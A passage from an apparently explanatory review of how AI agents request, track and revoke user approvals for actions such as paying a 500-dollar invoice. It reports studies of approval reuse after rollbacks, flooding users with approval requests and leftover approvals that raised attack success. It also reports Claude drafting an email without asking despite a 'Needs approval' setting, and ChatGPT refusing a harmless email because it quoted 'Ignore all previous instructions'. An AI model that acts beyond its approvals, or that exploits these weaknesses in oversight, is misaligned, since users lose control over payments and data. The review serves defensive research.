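CapLease keeps count of the decision instead of the token. Its record for the invoice starts with the identity of the authorised action:

σ = (user, operation, arguments, target),

where the operation and the complete arguments appear as digests. The session, the assistant and the token number are not part of σ. CapLease stores the session and the assistant separately, as limits on who may use the permission. When a crashed assistant restarts in a new session and proposes the same payment, σ is therefore unchanged.

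The second element is the confirmation event, e, which records that this user agreed to this action on this occasion. If the user taps "Approve" twice because the page is slow, both taps have to produce the same e so that one decision isn't mistaken for two.

The third is the budget, b, the number of times the action may run. For the invoice, b is 1. The whole authorisation is then

α = (σ, e, b).

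The runtime stores it in a durable record, one that survives crashes and restarts, and divides the budget into slots, one for each permitted execution. A payment goes through these steps:

1. The runtime looks for a record with this σ and e. If it finds none, it creates one whose slot has the state Issued. If a record already exists, the runtime returns that one, so an assistant that asks again gets no new permission.
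2. Before contacting the bank, the runtime checks the expiry and the arguments and atomically changes the slot from Issued to Prepared. It also computes an idempotency key, an identifier by which the bank can recognise a repeated request: k = H(ν, j, tool), where ν is the number of the record and j the number of the slot.
3. The runtime sends the payment together with k.
4. The bank's receipt repeats k. The runtime compares the two and changes the slot to Committed.
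5. If no receipt arrives, the slot stays Prepared and the runtime sends the same payment with the same k. If the bank has already paid, it returns the earlier result. If not, it pays now.

The "prepared" state between "approved" and "used" guards against crashes. Without it, if the runtime writes "used" before it calls the bank and then crashes, the approval is gone and the supplier may be unpaid. If it writes "used" afterwards, a crash can leave a valid approval for a payment that has already gone out. The runtime and the bank keep separate databases, which generally can't both be updated in a single step. "Prepared" means that the payment may have happened, so the runtime checks by repeating the same request instead of starting a new one.

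When the assistant hands the payment to a helper, CapLease uses up or reserves part of the original budget instead of giving the helper a new one, so the assistant and the helper can't both use that part.

### Three limits and what they depend on

For any authorisation α, CapLease is meant to guarantee that

N_issue ≤ b, N_admit ≤ b and N_effect ≤ b.

Each limit needs the assumptions of the one before it and adds its own:

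| Limit | What it counts | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| N_issue ≤ b | Slots the runtime makes available | Equivalent calls get the same σ, one decision always has the same e, and nobody sets the records back to an earlier state |
| N_admit ≤ b | Slots on which the runtime starts work | The change from Issued to Prepared is atomic, and the runtime knows for certain who is asking |
| N_effect ≤ b | Payments the bank actually makes | The bank honours the idempotency key |

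The runtime may send a payment three times after two timeouts, but all three requests belong to one slot, so N_admit stays at 1. The proof by Xu and colleagues follows from the order of the steps. The bank can make at most one payment for each slot on which work has started, and work can start only on a slot that exists, so

N_effect ≤ N_admit ≤ N_issue ≤ b.

If the bank ignores the key, the first inequality in this chain no longer holds. The runtime still starts only one payment, but it can't guarantee that only one takes place.

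### How the designs compare

Xu and colleagues ran several systems through 282 constructed workflows. The figures are the share of workflows in which each failure got past the system:

| System | Unauthorised first call | Changed arguments | New token for the same decision | Same token used twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Progent | 11% | 17% | 100% | 100% |
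| PACT | 1.4% | 3.2% | 100% | 100% |
| AIRGuard | 1.1% | 2.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SUDP | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Counting uses, without an authority check | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CapLease with an authority check | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Server ledger with an authority check | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

PACT tracks where each argument came from, and AIRGuard checks authority just before an action. Like Progent, they decide whether a call is allowed, and a second 500-dollar payment to the supplier is as allowed as the first. Their 100% in the last two columns therefore means only that they don't count how many times an action has run. The system in the row for counting without an authority check has the opposite gap, since it limits how often an action runs but doesn't check whether the user wanted it.

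The result for SUDP needs more caution because the test let one earlier confirmation lead to several grants. In the protocol as described, every grant needs a fresh signature from the user's device, so a second payment would normally require a second approval. A product that signs automatically after one click may well behave as the test assumed, but a user who approves each grant would not experience SUDP that way.

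The most useful comparison is probably between CapLease and the server ledger, an ordinary database. Both go through the same states, but CapLease gives the program that makes the payment a signed document with the details, while the server ledger gives it only a reference to the record. The two did equally well throughout. A developer who wants to prevent replay can therefore use a database table without the signed document, which mainly helps when separate programs need to inspect the terms of a permission.

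Both designs also passed tests with eight simultaneous requests for one approval. Xu and colleagues killed and restarted the process at twelve points, in 12,000 runs, and found no excess payment as long as the receiving service honoured the key. A system could pass such tests by refusing everything, so they also checked 1,128 legitimate cases, with budgets of 1, 2, 5 or 10, and all of them could use their full budget. The bookkeeping took 0.92 milliseconds on average. A correct program should produce no failures in these tests, so the results mostly show that the implementation matches the design.

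Explaining a refusal can also help the assistant finish its task safely. On 100 tasks that included an attack, assistants safely finished 9 when the runtime only refused the bad call, 37 when it also gave structured feedback, and 55 when the assistant then replanned around the stated reason. If an assistant tries to repeat a payment, the most helpful response is presumably the receipt for the first payment.

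### When the receiving service ignores the key

CapLease's last limit works only if the receiving service, such as a bank, checks keys. When Xu and colleagues replaced that service with one that ignored keys, duplicates occurred again whenever the action took effect but the process stopped before the receipt arrived.

Many services do not accept these keys. Li built a sandbox of six simulated services modelled on common ones, and in its ordinary version only the billing service and one social network accept them. An assistant there could safely retry a card charge, but it might email a receipt to the accountant twice. That would be a nuisance, but a duplicate order to a supplier could be expensive.

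The usual substitute for a key is to have the assistant check the account's recent transactions and pay again only if the payment isn't there. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a wrapper that does this for services without keys but still leaves a small window in which duplicates can occur.

The window can be large when requests are slow. If the assistant checks the list of transactions while the first payment is still on its way, it finds the list empty and pays again, and then the first payment arrives. In runs of this kind, the models that had almost never duplicated a payment after a lost confirmation duplicated it 56% of the time. The rate was 74% when the network delivered one request twice, which the assistant had no reason to suspect because the call appeared to succeed. Li injected these faults on purpose, so the rates don't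 indicate how often real payments go wrong.

Li also proves that better checking can't solve the problem of slow requests. If a payment request will arrive in three hours, every check before then gives the same answer as if the request had been lost. An assistant that eventually pays again after a lost request will therefore also pay again after a delayed one. The only solution is a known upper limit on how long a request can take.

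Waiting works with such a limit. When requests were always 90 seconds late, waiting 120 seconds before checking led to exactly one execution in 99% of runs. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, waiting an hour reached only 84%, and the average task took 50 minutes. Under the same varying delays, assistants with keys on every action reached 92% in about a minute.

Across all the faults, offering keys everywhere cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. Nearly all assistants used the keys without being told to. In the runs with slow requests, none of the 432 repeats that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from models that sent the first request without a key or made up a new key for the second, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one. This is a good reason for the runtime to create the key, as CapLease does, and for the model to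 have no control over it.

The software between the model and the service can also cause duplicates. Many programming libraries repeat a failed request without notifying the model. In Li's tests, these automatic retries cut the share of runs with exactly one execution from 72% to 50%.

If a service offers neither a key nor a time limit, the assistant's best option is to stop and tell the user that the outcome is unknown. Models did this most when they had no way to check the result. In runs where an action had succeeded but the model wasn't told, they turned to a human operator 87% of the time. They duplicated 13% of actions, compared with 28% to 31% when they could look up the result. A check that can't detect a slow request seems to give the model false confidence.

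### When are two payments the same?

A runtime can recognise a repeat only if it can detect that two calls mean the same thing. After a timeout, the model may retry a payment but write the memo as "Inv. 1042" instead of "Invoice 1042", or put spaces in the account number. A program that compares text would treat this as a new payment. CapLease wouldn't run it under the old confirmation, because the two don't match, but the user may get a second approval request and mistake it for the first.

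A general canonical form, with its fixed order and spacing, removes only superficial differences. CapLease adds rules for each tool, which might, for example, ignore spaces in an account number. Xu and colleagues tested it on 27 high-risk tools, with 324 pairs of calls that had the same effect and 324 pairs that didn't. The added rules cut the share of equivalent pairs that CapLease failed to match from 13.9% to 0.9%. CapLease never treated two different actions as the same, although with 324 pairs an error rate of up to about 1% could have gone unnoticed. It rejects ambiguous calls. Somebody has to write these rules for every tool, which is manageable for 27 tools but less so for the thousands on public servers.

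A user may also want to pay the same supplier the same amount twice, for example for two identical orders. Whether that works depends on how the runtime computes the key. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* derives it from the assistant, the type of action, the content of the call and a block of time. If the blocks are one hour long, a deliberate second payment within the same block gets the same key as the first, so the bank returns the old receipt and pays nothing. But if the assistant first attempts a single payment at 10:59 and retries it at 11:01, the keys differ and the supplier gets two payments.

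CapLease avoids both problems because its key depends on the record, and the record depends on the user's confirmation. A retry gets the same key no matter when it runs. A user who wants to pay twice can either approve a budget of two at the start or confirm again later, which creates a new e and a new record.

That second route also allows mistakes. If the assistant reports that a payment failed and asks again, a user who believes the report will confirm, and CapLease will treat this as a request for another payment. The record doesn't show whether the user wanted a second payment or was only retrying the first. The approval screen could at least warn that an identical payment went out, or may have gone out, two minutes earlier.

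### When the saved state goes back in time

Many runtimes save their state at checkpoints so that they can recover from a crash or let the user undo a step. Returning to a checkpoint, called a rollback, restores everything in the saved state to what it was then. If that state includes the mark showing that an approval was used, the rollback erases the mark but doesn't reverse the bank transfer.

In their audit of runtimes, Kodathala and colleagues tried to use an approval twice for the same call, for a different call, and again after a rollback. The approval mechanisms in the OpenAI Agents SDK, LangGraph, Google ADK, Agno and Pydantic AI enforced single use only until the rollback. Their approvals have no nonce or expiry and exist only as part of the run. The OpenAI SDK had passed the test for tying an approval to exact arguments, but this doesn't prevent reuse after a rollback, because the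 repeated call has the same arguments the user approved.

Two mechanisms, CrewAI's check before tool calls and AutoGen's code approval, passed all the single-use tests because they ask for approval again before every call. In Agno 3.0.9 and 3.0.10, repeating the call ran it twice. Version 3.1.3 fixed that, but a rollback still led to a second execution.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem in *Safe to Resume?* with an invoice payment in LangGraph. The program saved its state after the user approved the payment. Its next step was to make the payment and fetch the receipt, and it would save again only after doing both. Fetching the receipt failed after the money had left the account, so the latest saved state still showed the invoice as approved but unpaid. The program resumed from that state and paid a second time under the same approval. None of the systems they reviewed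 has a general way to keep saved state consistent with what has happened at outside services.

An idempotency key prevents an approval from being used again only if the key stays the same after the assistant is rolled back to a saved state. In an experiment in *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the assistant wrote the reference number for a 500-dollar transfer, and a simulated bank used that number to detect duplicates. After a rollback, the assistant wrote a different number, so the bank treated the transfer as new. This happened in all ten trials with a rollback and in none of the ten without one. The experiment used a single model, but the cause is general, since language models rarely produce the same random-looking string twice. A key computed from a record outside the saved state would have stayed the same.

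Zheng and colleagues also rolled back an assistant that had already used a single-use approval token. A service that checked only the token's signature accepted it again in both attempts, while a service that kept its own list of used tokens refused it every time.

Zheng and colleagues propose a remedy, ACRFence, which would keep a log of irreversible calls outside the assistant. After a rollback, a second language model would compare each new call with the log. If the call means the same as an earlier one, the assistant gets the old result back. If the payee or the amount has changed, the call stops until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the work. No one would have to write rules for every tool, but the second model can make mistakes or be tricked, and the system has not yet been built.

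The record of used approvals should therefore be stored where rolling back the assistant can't change it. CapLease assumes its database is stored this way, but restoring the database from a backup would also roll back the record. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report for HashiCorp Vault, a widely used program for storing passwords and keys, in which a single-use token reappeared after someone restored a snapshot. Whoever restores the record of approvals would need to compare it with the bank's list of payments before letting the assistant continue.

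## Who should answer approval requests, and how well do they do it?

An approval can fix every detail of a payment and still fail if whoever answers the request doesn't read it. The user can decide each call, approve a plan before the work starts, or write rules in advance. An automated reviewer, which is a model or classifier, can also answer in the user's place. For the 500-dollar invoice, the four arrangements compare as follows:

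| Arrangement | What the user does | Attention | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide each call | Answers for the search, the attachment, the payment and the email | Four interruptions | Full, as long as the user reads each request |
| Approve a plan | Reads "find the invoice, pay it, send the receipt" | One decision at the start | None over details the plan leaves open |
| Write rules | Sets, for example, "ask before spending, never delete" | Setup once, then upkeep | Depends on whether a rule fits the case and settles it |
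| Automated reviewer | Answers only what the reviewer passes on | Least | None over calls the reviewer wrongly lets through |

There is less evidence about approving a plan than about the other three. The user can read a plan for the invoice in seconds, but the account number is still in an unopened attachment, so the plan can't include it unless the user supplies it. A prose plan also doesn't restrict what the assistant can do until the runtime turns it into permissions. *AC4A* (2026) describes an access-control system that works out which permissions a plan needs and lets the user check and edit them before they take effect.

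The closest evidence from human participants concerns the timing of approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 48 participants preferred confirming steps during a task to confirming at the end. That preference doesn't show which timing catches more mistakes.

### What people did when an assistant overstepped

Yan compared the other three arrangements in August 2026. The participants were 113 people in the United States who don't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, an airport trip and tidying up afterwards. The day's tasks required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions. The other seven were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

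One group answered a request for every action. The second group answered requests for only ten actions, because a model had reviewed them all beforehand and approved the other eight. The third group wrote four rules before the day began, covering spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and private information, and set each one to "allow", "ask" or "never".

| | Every action | Model reviews first | Own rules |
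|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setup | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach requests approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| All overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

People who wrote their own rules got the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that answered every request (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the reviewed group, but that difference was no longer reliable after correction for testing several hypotheses. Yan later added participants to the rules group without random assignment, though the result was similar among the first 94 participants. Most required actions went ahead in all three groups.

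The rules failed mainly because participants set most of them to "ask". They then had to decide on requests during the day, and they usually said yes. Of the 148 overreach actions that went through in this group, participants had approved 133 by hand, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

The approval rate was high partly because the assistant's requests to read private messages went only to people who hadn't ruled them out. Ten of the 35 rule writers had set private information to "never". But this doesn't explain the whole gap. Among all 35 rule writers, the assistant read the messages of 19 (54%), compared with 12 of the 34 people (35%) who answered every request. The study can't show why, but one guess is that writing rules made people feel they had already been careful.

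Approving overreach also isn't always a mistake. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had requested but many travelers would welcome. Without that action, the approval rates fall to 32%, 40% and 61%, and the groups rank in the same order. Participants also had no money or privacy of their own at stake. All three groups reported feeling highly in control, so that feeling didn't indicate how much overreach they stopped.

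A real product can also make mistakes in working out which rule covers which tool, which Yan fixed in advance in the study. In a separate test, a model labelled the consequences of using each tool from its description. Under a simulated "never" rule, it failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rule covered and stopped 4% of those it didn't. Sending uncertain cases to the user cut the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. This step couldn't help with tools that the model had labelled wrongly but confidently.

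Narrower rules might work better than four broad ones. In *AC4A*, a user can write a sentence such as "grant access to calendar for July", and a model drafts the matching permission for the user to check. This makes rules easier to write, but the user still has to foresee the cases they need to cover.

Janus, a platform by Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues for comparing permission designs, includes a helper that turns one decision into a broader rule. According to Yan, its tests also showed that a rule suited to one case may not fit a later one. The tests used simulated users, so they provide evidence about how well rules carry over but not about how people behave.

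### What people say they would allow

Surveys can ask about far more situations than one simulated day, but they record intentions and self-descriptions. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 more widely, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions:

| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
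| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Look harder at requests to write, delete or gain privileges | 76.6% |
| Would never grant access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Would never grant access to email or other personal information | 58.9% |

Taken literally, the last figure means most of these people would never use an assistant to find an invoice in their mailbox. Yan's participants were less strict. Only 10 of 35 set private information to "never", and about a third of those who answered every request let the assistant read private messages. The two groups had different professions and were asked about different things, so the comparison is loose, but people's stated limits seem stricter than their decisions.

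People's reports of their own understanding may also be unreliable. In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood what their assistant does, but almost half of the people interviewed at length described partial understanding or none. One interviewee had approved an action and then watched the assistant do something different from what they expected.

The practitioners judged the same permission differently depending on whether it fit the task, how broad it was, and whether the assistant ran in an isolated environment. Almost all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access, which is sensible on a programmer's test machine but less so for a mailbox.

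*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, November 2025) added a measure of whether people's choices were right. The researchers showed 205 people short descriptions of tasks and asked each person 20 questions about sharing data with a tool. Five of those questions included data that the task didn't need. Participants could answer "always", "yes, but ask next time", "no, but ask next time" or "never".

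Only 3.0% of participants never shared more than necessary, and only 18.7% chose correctly for at least 90% of the data. Participants shared data about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed it was necessary, and 38% of the time when they correctly saw that it was unnecessary. Every question warned that the assistant might collect too much, so people in ordinary use may well be less careful. However, the researchers decided what counted as necessary, and some choices may reflect indifference rather than error.

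Participants were more cautious about finance than entertainment, choosing "always" in 22.2% of finance decisions and 55.6% of entertainment decisions. For a banking tool, the most common answer was "yes, but ask next time", at 50.6%. Yan's rule writers also preferred "ask". People seem to want to decide on payments themselves, although neither study shows that they decide well when asked.

### Approval fatigue

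Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests without reading them after seeing many. It affected phone users long before AI assistants. Salerno and colleagues summarize studies finding that Android users paid limited attention to permissions and often misunderstood them. Phones now mostly prompt users when an app needs a resource rather than at installation. Wu and colleagues point out that this suits apps that use few resources, but an assistant may need many pieces of data for one task.

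Salerno and colleagues cite a reported approval rate of 93% for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. A careful user would also approve 93% if 93 of every 100 requests were harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that people approve blindly. Measuring fatigue would require knowing how many of the approved requests should have been refused. But after a long run of harmless requests, users have little reason to expect that the next one matters, and one practitioner complained of having to click something every ten seconds.

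Clearer signs of fatigue come from accidents. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding assistants misusing access to files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without demonstrated harm. The researchers labelled the causes with a model's help and checked its output by hand. One report could have several causes:

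| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| The software around the model, such as filters and sandboxes | 218 |
| The model | 168 |
| The user's review | 105 |
| – the user had approved everything automatically | 80 |
| – the request didn't show what the action would do | 31 |

At least six reports involved both problems with the user's review. "YOLO mode" is a common name for settings that approve everything. Zhong and colleagues attribute its use to the burden of answering hundreds of requests in one session. Sandboxes add to that burden because some assistants offer to rerun a command outside the sandbox when it fails inside. Repeated offers push users to switch the sandbox off.

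Approval requests can also be uninformative, so that a user who reads every word still misses the harm. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. When a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file, Codex requested approval for a long shell script and offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that can edit any file in place. A tired user who accepted the offer would have approved much more than one replacement.

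These counts can't show how often fatigue causes harm. People post about a deleted project but rarely about a request that made them stop in time, and nobody knows how many sessions went without incident for the 290 that were reported. The 80 users with automatic approval might also have missed the problem if the assistant had asked. User review was a contributing cause in about 36% of the reports, fewer than the model or the software around it, so better answers from users would address only part of the problem.

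### What products let the user choose

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared 21 research systems with five commercial assistants. They started with 30 candidates published between 2024 and 2026 and kept those that let individual users set permissions for an assistant with tools. For each system, they recorded how the user states a policy, how the system translates it, and what enforces it.

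Twelve of the 21 systems reduce the user's work in setting permissions. Six of these accept rules in plain language, five predict a policy from the request or other context, and one, by Wu and colleagues, learns from a few earlier choices. Only three systems have the user judge individual cases while the assistant works. None of the systems combines little effort for the user with a formally defined policy and enforcement by code that gives the same answer every time.

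For the commercial assistants, Michael and Roesner created test accounts in late May and early June 2026, connected a Gmail account or a local folder, and repeated simple tasks under each available setting. They found these approval options:

| Assistant | How it handled approvals |
|---|---|
| Claude | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission |
| Claude Cowork | Asked the user for access to files |
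| ChatGPT, chat mode | Asked about every action covered by a permission, with no way to approve in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | Offered no permission settings for its remote browser |
| Codex | Asked by default, with optional automated review for the whole session |

Four of the five therefore relied on the user's answers at least part of the time, as only three research systems do. In ChatGPT's chat mode, the user couldn't turn off approval requests, but in agent mode the assistant opened Gmail through its browser without asking. A user who expected agent mode to ask because chat mode did would have been wrong.

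Claude's "Needs approval" setting didn't always produce a request. With it on, Claude created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log marked the call as requiring no approval. Michael and Roesner infer that a model sometimes reviews the call without telling the user. They reproduced the behavior on at least three occasions in June and July and informed Anthropic on July 2. They mention no later fix.

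A draft is a mild case because nothing left the mailbox, and it doesn't show that Claude would send an email or pay an invoice the same way. When the researchers asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their request. That explanation is only model output, so the log is better evidence, and it shows that the setting didn't do what its name implied. The only stricter option was to block the tool completely.

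### When a model answers instead of the user

Some products openly offer automated review of approval requests. Claude Code has an auto mode, which users can turn on or off, where a model decides on approvals. It also has a mode that skips approvals, with no reviewer. Codex's automated review is off by default and covers every tool in the session, so a user can't let it approve mailbox searches and still decide on payments themselves.

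A model that reviews actions can spare the user some approvals, but it can also block actions the user legitimately wants. When Michael and Roesner asked ChatGPT to send an email containing the words "Ignore all previous instructions", it refused on safety grounds.

A reviewer's performance depends heavily on what it sees. In tests by Kodathala and colleagues, language models refused far more harmful requests when they saw a trusted card instead of the assistant's own description. In Yan's study, the reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5, saw the task, the preceding scene, the current request and a neutral description of each action, but none of the assistant's scripted dialogue. It referred all seven overreach actions to the user, along with three of the 11 required actions.

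That is a good result, but seven actions are too few to establish a rate of missed harm, and none of them contained text meant to fool the reviewer. Yan reports that in AmPermBench, a test of Claude Code's auto mode, automated review missed some actions beyond the user's permission when requests were deliberately ambiguous. The request to "sort out the supplier's invoices" is ambiguous in this way.

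In Yan's reviewed group, the model reviewer flagged every overreach action, but participants still approved 46.1% of the resulting requests. The reviewer could only allow an action or pass it to the participant. If it had been able to refuse, it could have blocked all seven overreach actions, but it might also have blocked the three required actions it was unsure about.

A reviewer can instead try to predict how the particular user would answer. Wu and colleagues did this using the answers from their study, with a language model that was given some of the user's earlier choices and the choices of similar people. Its predictions matched the user's answer in 85.1% of cases. Without any history from that user, accuracy was 66.9%, and adding answers to one to four earlier tasks improved this by 10.8%. When the model made only high-confidence predictions and left the other cases undecided, its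 accuracy rose to 94.4%.

But the participants overshared, so a predictor that matched their decisions perfectly would not protect them from oversharing. Prediction is also likely to be hardest where mistakes do the most harm. About 85% of participants gave the same answer to every request about entertainment or the smart home, allowing or denying all of them, but only 32% to 44% did so for shopping, finance and travel.

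### Limits on how often an assistant can ask

An assistant that keeps asking has more chances to get a yes, whether an attacker controls it or it is merely stuck. If the user misses a harmful request with probability m, and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of n requests gets through is

1 − (1 − m)^n.

With an invented m of 0.2, this comes to 49% for three requests and 99% for 20. Fatigue increases these percentages by raising m with each request.

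Kodathala and colleagues could measure floods in seven of the runtimes they audited, and none of the seven limited them. In five, a single turn of the model produced 20 waiting approvals. Their own gateway, Agent Step-Up, sets four limits by default:

- A session can have one request waiting, and identical repeats count as the same request.
- A session can make six calls a minute.
- A user can have three requests waiting across all sessions, so opening new sessions doesn't get around the first limit.
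- After three refusals, the gateway locks the requester out.

In simulation, flooding succeeded in every run without these limits and in 45% to 60% of runs with them. The approver was again a program with assumed error rates, and the percentages are imprecise because each setting had only 20 runs. In the formula, the limits reduce n but leave m unchanged, so they help only partly. An approver who misses one request in five will sometimes miss the first. Lowering m requires a clearer card or a more attentive approver.

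Limits also affect legitimate work. A user paying ten invoices would see the requests one at a time, and if they refused three payments because the memo was wrong, the assistant would be locked out before it could correct the fourth. That seems acceptable for payments. For a coding assistant that runs hundreds of commands, a limit of six calls a minute would be unworkable unless policy let most of them through without a request, and then the limits would no longer cover those calls.

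### Do fewer requests lead to better answers?

The usual remedy for fatigue is to ask less often and choose the questions better. Whether this helps depends on what happens to the actions the user no longer sees. Let b be the share of harmful actions that a rule or reviewer blocks by itself, r the share it passes on to the user, and u the share of those that the user refuses. The total share blocked is then

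B = b + r × u.

Whatever is neither blocked nor passed on goes through without the user's knowledge. Yan's counts give these values for overreach:

| | b | r | u | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Model reviews first | 0 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Own rules | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

Seven of the ten requests the reviewed group saw deserved a refusal, compared with seven of 18 in the group that answered everything. The reviewed group still refused slightly fewer of the requests that deserved it, whereas u should have risen if better-chosen requests made people more careful. The review saved each person eight requests and about 22 seconds but did not improve the answers.

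This counts against the strong claim that people decide better when they decide less often, but it doesn't test fatigue, which is supposed to build up over weeks, because participants spent only about two minutes on requests. Suppose, with invented figures, that months of constant requests push u down to 0.2. If a reviewer forwards 90% of harmful actions and misses the rest, and the user still refuses half of those forwarded, 45% are blocked instead of 20%. If u had stayed at 0.6, adding the same reviewer would have reduced the share blocked from 60% to 45%. Nobody has measured how u changes in the same people over months of real use, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

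Raising b is a safer way to reduce requests because it doesn't rely on anyone's attention. Both private-data actions in Yan's simulated day were overreach, so a "never" rule for private information would have blocked no required action. If all 35 rule writers had chosen that rule, with everything else unchanged, they would have blocked 54% of overreach instead of 40%, and the assistant would have asked them for approval less often. But people can't know in advance that a firm rule will block no required actions. A ban on reading mail, for example, would make the invoice task impossible.

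When software can reverse an action, it can skip the approval request and let the user check the result. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a layer between a coding assistant and the user's files. It holds all changes until the user accepts them and asks for approval mainly before the assistant accesses files outside the project. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed 0.4 answers from the user per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and completed 99% and 98% of the tasks, respectively. Codex also needed only 0.4 answers per task without YoloFS, so this is one of several ways to reduce requests.

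A second test used 11 tasks with hidden damage, such as a formatting program that also deleted documents. The assistant noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it considered the changes normal and left them for the user's final review. A program stood in for the user in these experiments, so nobody knows how many people would have noticed the damage in those three tasks. People can also come to accept a long list of changes at the end of a session without reading it.

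Software could also use the user's past answers to decide which approval requests to drop. Yan suggests that after repeated approvals for one recipient, the assistant could propose a rule for that recipient and keep asking about new recipients. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. Asking the user to confirm the rule addresses this only if they read that request more carefully than earlier ones. A narrow rule, such as one covering only "emails with receipts to this accountant", limits the damage if they don't.

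For the invoice, the assistant could search the mailbox and open the attachment without asking, within limits the user has set. A rule could block email to addresses the user hasn't saved, and the runtime could hold the message to the accountant for a minute so the user can stop it. Only the payment would then need approval. That approval has to come before the money is sent, because the bank may not return it.

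## Can the user take a permission back?

Once the supplier has its 500 dollars, the user may want to disconnect the bank account. Or the user may realise halfway through that the invoice is a fake and want everything to stop. Revoking a permission is harder than granting it, because even a small task can leave permissions in several places, and different parties control them:

| What the user may want to withdraw | Where it sits | Who can cancel it |
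|---|---|---|
| A pending approval | The runtime's list of approvals | The user, until the payment starts |
| A standing grant, such as "always allow" | A settings file or a saved session | The user, if the product shows the grant |
| A connector's credential | A token in the runtime, issued by the bank or mail provider | The issuer, at the request of the user or the assistant's software |
| Access passed to a helper agent | The helper's own token or session | Whoever issued that token |
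| A scheduled task | A queue on a server, or the bank's list of future transfers | Whoever runs the queue |
| A stored memory | Notes that the runtime adds to later prompts | The user, if the product allows editing |

A stored memory can bring an old permission back into use, even though it grants no permission itself. A note such as "always pay this supplier at once" may lead the model to propose a payment, and a forgotten standing grant would then let the payment through. The user has to delete both the note and the grant.

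Some permissions should be withdrawn without the user having to act. Surapani and colleagues list events that should trigger a withdrawal, including the end of a task, the removal of a tool, a leaked credential and a detected prompt injection. They also distinguish between suspending, retiring and deleting an assistant, so that the records of what it did survive.

### Permissions the user has forgotten

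Standing grants are easy to overlook because they take effect precisely when the assistant doesn't ask. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Consent Outlives Context*, examined how eight coding assistants store approvals and found that approvals can outlast the task or session in which the user gave them. Four of the eight store rules that allow later commands:

| Assistant | What one stored approval covers |
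|---|---|
| Codex | Commands that begin the same way |
| Gemini CLI | Commands that start with the same program |
| Goose | Every call to the same tool |
| OpenCode | The exact command, within one project |

In live tests on Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose, approvals left over from harmless tasks raised the success rate of attacks by 24.9 percentage points on average. The user had a good reason to grant each approval at the time, but the researchers chose tasks that would leave behind approvals useful to an attacker. Approvals left over from ordinary work would probably help an attacker less.

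Users can withdraw a rule only if they know it exists. *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal by Silverlock on Cloudflare's blog, suggests using the activity log to find permissions that have gone unused over many successful runs. The system proposes revoking them, but a person decides, because an unused permission may cover a rare but important case, such as recovering from a failure. In a company, reading such proposals is somebody's job, whereas a private user would just have one more request to click through.

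### How a withdrawal reaches the bank

When a user connects a bank account through OAuth, the assistant's software usually gets two tokens. It sends the access token with each request and uses the refresh token to get a new access token when the old one expires. The RFC 7009 standard lets the software ask the server that issued a token to cancel it.

Whether the withdrawal takes effect immediately depends on how the bank checks access tokens. If its payment service verifies only the signature and expiry time, without checking with the issuing server, it will accept the withdrawn token until the token expires.

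Suppose a token lasts for a time T, the assistant gets a new one whenever the old one runs out, and the user withdraws the permission at a random moment. The current token then has T/2 left on average. With one call every ten seconds, the designs compare like this:

| Design | Average delay | Longest delay | Calls still accepted, on average | Contacts with the issuer per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
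| 60-minute token, no checking back | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 180 | 1 |
| Five-minute token, no checking back | 2.5 minutes | 5 minutes | 15 | 12 |
| Check of a central record at every call | None | None | 0, apart from a call already under way | 360 |

The first two rows assume that the issuer also cancels the refresh token. Otherwise the assistant renews its access and the withdrawal has no effect. Many programs renew tokens early, which lengthens the delay. If a program replaces a 60-minute token every 50 minutes, the token has 35 minutes left on average when the user withdraws permission.

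A delay of two or three minutes in revoking access may be tolerable for reading a mailbox but is too long for payments, because fifteen transfers of 500 dollars in that time would total 7,500 dollars if no other limit stopped them.

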